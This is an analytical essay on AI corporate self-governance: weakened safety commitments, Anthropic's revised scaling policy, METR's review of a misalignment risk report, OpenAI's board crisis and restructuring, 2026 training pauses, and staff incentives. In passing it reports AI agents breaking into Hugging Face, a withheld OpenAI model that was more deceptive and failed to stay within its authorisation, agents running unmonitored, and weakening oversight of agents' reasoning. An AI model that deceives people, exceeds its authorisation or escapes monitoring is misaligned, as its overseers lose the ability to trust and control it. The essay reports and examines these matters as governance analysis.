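Zhu's other main finding is that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to about 48 percent, and companies strengthened or added slightly more commitments than they cut back. Neither percentage is a good measure of whether the frameworks became safer overall, since a new promise to hold an annual review would not make up for the loss of a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

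Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the difference almost disappears (33 percent against 30 percent). Companies apparently mentioned the affected part of the framework about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the change clear when it loosened a commitment. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The lack of clarity could be deliberate, or the people writing the changelogs could just have been more interested in what they had added.

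Anthropic's model Claude first classified all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and checked a sample of the others. Claude models also carried out all the later reliability tests, so no second person has independently classified the data. Two of those models disagreed with Zhu fairly often about whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Researchers would normally consider this much disagreement too high even for tentative conclusions.

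The strict rate barely changed when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, falling from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, so it is less reliable.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known revision concerns what seemed to be the strongest promise in any of these frameworks. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company would "pause training" until that security was ready.

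A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes a recommendation that developers proceed with very capable models only after making a strong argument that the models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them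 unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own measures are not yet as good. It makes no promise to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when race pressure would be greatest.

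The company's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

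Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It said the thresholds were harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the models would help a real attacker much. Laboratory trials gave better evidence but took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. A company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. The political climate had also turned against regulation.

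Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, note that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's risk estimates less honest if the company also decides when the promise applies.

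Critics replied that the promise was worth having only if it held when keeping it became difficult. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety promises. In a second post on the policy, he wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

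Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the new version, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might if competitors did not adopt similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

Karnofsky has the better case on the narrow question. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while careless ones moved ahead, had not yet arisen. The critics' complaint does not depend on Anthropic having refused to pause when it had to. Anthropic changed the policy through a procedure it had published. But this makes the episode more worrying for self-regulation, because a company can drop a promise without breaking it. Such a promise restrains a company only as far as withdrawing it would hurt the company, and Anthropic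 evidently found that harm bearable.

Williams and Freund viewed the change fairly favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the Risk Reports that the new policy requires every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But they thought the company could have made more unilateral commitments, such as requiring board approval before it released models above a certain level of capability. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

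Anthropic announced that it was ending the pause promise, but it was less open about the rest of the revision. Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic did not mention, for example, that it had ended its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also did not publish a marked-up copy of the revision, which was the largest it had made.

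The remaining promises also depend on Anthropic's own judgement of when they apply. The company counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in November 2026 that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Cotra had read a METR investigation of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. Even with such evidence, outsiders cannot overrule Anthropic's reading of a threshold.

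### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A risk report contains factual claims as well as promises, and outsiders can check whether the claims are well supported. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 covers three dangers: misaligned AI (systems that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese trade report.

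METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe, as of July, was low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the method but agreed with the conclusion.

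How long the low estimate will hold depends on the reason for it. On METR's account, it owes more to the model's limited capabilities than to the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. The August conclusion therefore gives little assurance about a more capable model, for which the safeguards would need to be checked first.

METR also saw examples left out of the public report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider relying on public documents, as Wang and colleagues had to, would have thought the company's practice better than it was. The usual worry about their study is the opposite, that it makes companies' practice look worse than it is.

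The review covers only one part of one company's report, so it doesn't show how other developers would fare. Anthropic may look worse than they do partly because it lets outsiders see more. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. A company interested only in its image would probably have left that out.

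Outside review can also get a company to correct its claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

### Whether profit explains the record

The three scoring studies do not show whether the pursuit of profit has weakened companies' promises. Wang's team looked for evidence that companies had kept promises, Stelling's team assessed what the frameworks required, and Zhu recorded how the text changed. A company could have got the same scores for reasons unrelated to competition. Competitive pressure could well weaken promises, however. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that it "actively erodes commitments", and rates voluntary commitments as failing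 on four of its six measures of good governance.

A developer may weaken a commitment because it has learned something. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing. Under Zhu's rules, promising to do something less often counts as a weakening, but the change might have made the tests better. A developer that never revised a policy written in 2023, when language models did little more than chat, would not obviously be more responsible than one that did.

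Companies may also follow practices they do not publish, such as measures to secure model weights. And a company may drop a promise from its framework but continue to do what it promised. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection when it adopted version 3.

Anthropic's own explanation is the most direct evidence that competition played a part, because the company named its rivals as the reason. Other developers have made similar provisions. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind's allows it to consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models, as Zhu records.

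Yet competition is not quite the same as profit. Anthropic argues that it could not do safety research if it fell behind, and a non-profit that wanted to influence the technology could say the same. The company may be sincere, in which case a developer with good intentions is responding to race pressure, or it may be making a convenient argument because pausing would lose it a great deal of money. The text of the policy is compatible with both readings.

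The evidence that outsiders cannot count on developers' safety promises is fairly strong, even though the evidence that profit undermined those promises is only suggestive. The reason a developer withdraws a promise matters less than it might seem when judging whether promises reliably restrain developers. A hospital deciding whether to trust a promise needs to know whether it will still be in force next year, and gains little from learning that the developer would withdraw it for honourable reasons.

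Zhu has released the data, so researchers could look for better evidence about the cause by sorting the commitments by how much they cost to keep and checking whether companies weakened the expensive ones more often. If commercial pressure is the cause, promises to delay a launch should be weakened more often than promises to publish a summary. Researchers could also check whether revisions tended to come just before a company's own launches or just after a rival's. Comparing companies with developers that sell nothing, such as university or government laboratories, would help too, although few of those train models of similar power.

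Companies hold the most informative records, which would show how much testing time the safety team asked for and got, what it recommended, and what managers knew about a competitor's plans when they overruled it. If managers regularly cut tests short after hearing of a rival's launch date, but not otherwise, it would be hard to attribute the difference to learning. The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord might be able to see such records, but the accord does not require them to look.

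## Whether boards and charters can restrain a developer

Managers who make a safety promise can also withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to make restraint last longer by writing a public purpose into their charters and giving some control to people with little or no financial stake. How much those people can do depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them, and who can sue if they neglect the purpose.

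### Who appoints, who dismisses and who can sue

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company. A charity has no owners, and its directors usually choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out. State attorneys general supervise charities and can intervene if the directors neglect the charity's mission. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, controls OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells OpenAI's models.

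A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) explain that this form lets directors give up profit for the public good but hardly ever forces them to. They note that neither the statute nor any court has specified how much weight directors must give each interest. A decision stands if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it.

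Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, so the public depends on investors to enforce a duty meant partly to protect it from them. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, that stake would be worth $28 billion. A person harmed by a chatbot could sue over the injury but not over the directors' neglect of the public benefit.

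Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to install directors willing to do so.

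A board safety committee is a small group of directors who oversee safety decisions. OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Who can remove or overrule them | Who can go to court |
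|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board, including its safety committee | The board itself | The board itself | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| OpenAI Group's board | The Foundation | The Foundation; two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the directors each year | Shareholders with at least 2 percent |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | Founders and employees together | Under its original terms, the company and some large, long-standing shareholders |
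| Anthropic's board | The trust elects a majority; the founders control the vote on the rest | The trust, for the directors it elects | Shareholders with at least $2 million of shares |

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations were too small for what its directors wanted to build. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. They capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit in full control. The company told investors it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

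On paper, this arrangement was very strong protection against the profit motive. The directors apparently had no duty to make money for investors, and they seem to have owned little or none of the company.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors told Altman by video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Press accounts that Fried and Reiter collect suggest the directors also worried about how fast Altman was bringing products to market. They reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest.

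Microsoft, which by then owned 49 percent of the subsidiary, had only a few minutes' notice of Altman's firing. It publicly supported the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

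Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Two days later the board gave in. All but one of its members left, Altman returned as chief executive, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

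Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had joined OpenAI hoping that its structure could be a model for others. In May 2024, they argued in *The Economist* (reprinted in *Mint* as *AI firms can't be left to govern themselves*) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should regulate.

OpenAI had given a different account that March, after the law firm WilmerHale finished an investigation for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

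These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it will struggle to judge whether the company's products are safe, even if no particular product worries it. OpenAI's summary makes it harder to describe the episode simply as a board stopping a dangerous release, but Toner and McCauley's point, that the board could not keep its decision in place, does not depend on that description.

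### Where the pressure came from

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because 700 people could move together to an employer with the money to pay them.

The role of profit in this is less clear. Investors had an obvious financial motive. Many employees owned a share of the company and would have lost heavily if it collapsed, but they may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board would not explain itself. University staff might also have revolted over a badly explained dismissal. Toner and McCauley's conclusion is therefore broader than this one case can support. The case gives much better support to the narrower conclusion that a board's legal power has little effect when the people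 it overrules can rebuild the business elsewhere.

Staff do not always push for speed. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the United States government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

Fried and Reiter worry that mission-minded directors can do too much, because nobody can replace them if they misjudge. The more common criticism is that such directors do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021, against the wishes of its owner Unilever, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice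 cream there permanently. Similarly, OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman but lost their own seats, and researchers with a reputation for caution later left to start competitors.

That comparison covers only two companies, and its conclusion about OpenAI is uncertain. Fried and Reiter cite Sutskever and Murati as cautious researchers who left, but both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Nobody knows whether they would have stayed if the board had not dismissed him. Still, a future director considering dismissing a chief executive over safety will remember that Altman was reinstated.

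### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. The plan would also remove the cap on profits, as the investor SoftBank had required as a condition of new funding. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talks with them and with what it called "civic leaders", the company agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general accepted the revised plan that October.

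The attorneys general obtained substantial conditions. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a majority of whom must be independent of management. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, a far stricter duty than the usual one of balancing the two. The Foundation keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and must be chaired by a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. If the Foundation neglects these duties, the attorneys general can apparently step in.

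OpenAI's plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, so the strongest limits in its present charter are due in good part to public officials. They had this leverage only because OpenAI started as a charity. Most developers did not start as charities, and Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to expect many companies to adopt such controls voluntarily. According to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Sutskever and Murati did not adopt them at the companies they founded.

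Another weakness is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it is meant to control. Altman is on both boards. The Foundation also owns 26 percent of the company, so it has more to spend on its charitable work when the company does well. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. He thinks its members are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but they are no more constrained by investors than the directors of 2023 were. The charter lets the committee stop a launch over the objections of managers and shareholders, but the public has not yet seen it do so.

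### Decisions to hold back in 2026

The best evidence for self-regulation is that both companies restrained themselves several times in 2026. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan). In September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026).

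OpenAI publicly confirmed its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while AFP calls it a cancellation. "Cancellation" seems more accurate, since Jain said that OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer.

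OpenAI must have given something up by withholding a nearly finished model. But paying customers would have noticed the faults that Jain described, so OpenAI may also have had good commercial reasons to hold the model back. We can infer less from this case about what OpenAI would do with a popular model that carried a small risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's latest delay is harder to explain in that way. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, an Argentine report, he wrote that the delay of at least six weeks did not follow any safety incident. Anthropic is using the time to improve security and has moved technical staff to safety work, including some from the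 teams that make models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report that gives no end date for the pause. Amodei called the delays "costly".

It is difficult to say how much waiting will cost Anthropic. It released two new frontier models earlier in November and can keep selling them while it waits. The loss depends mainly on whether customers move to a competitor whose next model arrives first. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

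In all of these cases, the people who run the company appear to have made the decision. Neither Beaumont nor AFP mentions OpenAI's safety committee, and Amodei announced the delay at Anthropic. The cases show that managers can choose restraint, but they offer little evidence that boards or trusts can impose it. Evidence of that would be a case in which a committee refused a launch that managers wanted.

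Managers can also change their minds. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume training. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models after promising in the autumn to slow down, though not to stop.

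Outsiders can easily see whether a model is on sale, but it is harder to tell whether a company has begun to train one, or whether it would have been ready to start in November anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

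Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that did not comply could endanger the public (Diario TI). He wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, while Anthropic has set itself a trial period of 14 days. The comparison is rough because the two rules do not cover quite the same models, but the gap is consistent with race pressure. A company under that pressure would do part of what it thinks necessary and ask for a law that made its rivals do the rest.

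### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its valuation reached $2 trillion that day and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

Anthropic's directors must still balance profit with the public benefit now that the company is listed, but many more shareholders can sue over how they do it. Delaware law lets a shareholder of a listed public benefit corporation bring such a suit if they own at least 2 percent of the company or $2 million of shares, whichever is less, and 2 percent of Anthropic is now about $26 billion. Most investors who sued would presumably complain of too little profit, not too little safety. Anthropic has prepared for this by warning investors in its prospectus of decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic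 leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders who bought after reading that would find it hard to argue that a delayed model had surprised them. The warning reduces the legal risk of acting cautiously, but it doesn't require the company to do so.

Public investors have little voting power. Their shares carry at most 49.9 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and seven of Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share that carries the other 50.1 percent. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Amodei's sister Daniela, on the committee that nominates directors (KSL).

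This protects the founders from shareholders but leaves open who would restrain the founders. The trust could do so through the directors it elects, but the founders and employees can together overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. Mowshowitz also describes the trust as looking like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could dismiss the trustees. Fried approved of that power because trustees who feared dismissal would not go too far. He and Reiter acknowledge that the same fear could stop trustees from going far enough.

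Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling. A falling share price makes raising money more expensive and shares less useful for attracting staff. It also affects the founders, who each held more than 240 million shares in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, which would leave each with roughly 48 million. There is little evidence so far of how investors react to caution. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the Monday of Amodei's essay, but Common Dreams reports that he published it that night, so the rise was probably not a response to the delay.

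Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and as offering most measures to slow development only if the whole industry adopts them. The six-week delay a month later went further than the prospectus suggested, which is some evidence that the listing has not yet made the company less cautious. Two weeks of trading is too short to learn much more.

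OpenAI, which is still private, announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing but might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". At the time it was leaning towards listing in 2027, and its bankers had warned that volatile technology shares could put investors off, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). In September, Altman gave safety as the reason for waiting, but the company already had commercial reasons to wait, so the delay is weak evidence that safety came first.

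A listing could also reopen the 2025 settlement. Investors may pay less for a company whose directors must ignore them on safety, and Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to change the terms. The attorneys general could refuse, and because they answer to voters, OpenAI's staff and investors could not force them out as they did the directors in 2023.

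## What engineers are rewarded for

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were powerful enough to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed. Engineers know the systems better than any director does, and if they used that power to insist on safety, they could make up for weak promises and weak boards. The third premise of the case against self-regulation is that engineers' own incentives discourage them from doing so.

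Pay, promotion, fear of dismissal and the beliefs that lead people to take these jobs can all affect an engineer's judgement, but in different ways. For example, pay might lead an engineer to underestimate a danger, while fear of dismissal might keep an engineer who estimated it correctly from speaking up.

### Pay and shares

Developers pay their staff partly in shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. This equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. On 30 September 2026, people holding Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). They could buy shares for $2.91 on average, while investors paid $83 when the company listed in November.

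Hill.com, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in equity after the listing and about 600 held more than $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees were millionaires, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower share price. Anthropic does not disclose what individuals own.

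This wealth mostly gives staff the same incentives as the company. If delaying a model lowers the share price by 1 percent, an engineer with $10 million in shares loses $100,000. The same engineer loses nearly everything if an accident ruins the company, but loses nothing from harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for. Engineers paid this way have good reason to prevent the accidents that worry investors, but they are not an independent check on risks that investors ignore.

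One engineer can seldom move the share price, so a purely selfish engineer would gain little by slanting a test result. The more plausible danger is that people who gain when a company does well start to interpret evidence in its favor without noticing.

Money can also make people more independent. Anthropic allowed staff other than its founders to sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and they may sell another 35 percent after the 2026 results. An engineer who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose the job. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts to charity. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company will give three times as much. Employees can't profit from the shares they pledge, but those who care about the charity will still want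 the share price to be high.

Some people give up the money. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before his equity was due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Hill's chief executive says that very few employees leave Anthropic and that they understand what they would give up by leaving. Equity could be keeping doubters in their jobs, but people also stay at companies they believe in.

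### Promotion and product launches

The best evidence on promotion comes from the wider technology industry. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible-AI programmes at technology companies. The interviewees found their colleagues friendly but had little authority. Managers judged product teams by launch dates and measures such as revenue or monthly users, so engineers who stopped to investigate an ethical problem risked missing the targets their promotion depended on.

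One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if that meant "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing that would protect him.

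Ethics workers did better when product teams consulted them early, before a launch date was at risk. Some avoided the word "ethics" and presented their advice as a way to make a better product. This works for faults that customers dislike, but a precaution against a rare disaster would be hard to present as a product improvement.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Four of those who agreed worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The study is therefore good evidence about the obstacles ethics workers meet, but not about how common those obstacles are. Its evidence on promotion also comes from what people said, not from promotion records.

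The findings only partly apply to today's AI developers. The interviewees mostly dealt with issues such as fairness, for which their companies had no agreed standard, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have safety frameworks and large teams that test models before release. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems publicly explained why the model had fallen short, which gave the safety staff a standing that few of the interviewees had. But when Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though he was criticizing the company's priorities and did not mention promotions.

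### Exit agreements and dismissals

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. The terms also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to act responsibly, refused to sign so that he could still criticise the company, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026). He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

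Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. The company then dropped the terms from its standard paperwork and released former employees from their promises, unless the promise was mutual. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat may still have worked, because the company had no reason to carry it out against people who obeyed. We do not know how many former employees had kept quiet.

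At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had played a large part in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what they had described in a public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

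Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that investigated the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

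Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a real rule, and their managers may have enforced it more strictly because of their criticism. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that OpenAI used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz cites that case as one reason for scepticism, though he accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot publish. OpenAI has not said which rule the researchers broke, what they shared, or whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs, so outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts.

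The dismissals may discourage other staff, whatever the motive was. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, employees who are unsure what they may share with an evaluator will find it safest to share very little. This could weaken the external audits that OpenAI promised in the White House accord, because auditors often need someone inside the company to tell them where to look.

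### Who takes these jobs

Even if pay and fear had no influence, the staff of an AI developer would not be a representative sample of experts, because people who think nobody should build such systems rarely apply. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) reported that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first, but also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models. In The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), Coxon said that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

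Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. Sixty think it would be wrong to build the technology at that risk, while 40 think careful people should build it before careless ones do. If only the 40 join a developer, its staff will all think the work should continue, although most of the researchers disagree. A government that asked the staff whether to go ahead would therefore get a very unrepresentative answer, even though their estimate of the risk is the same as everyone else's.

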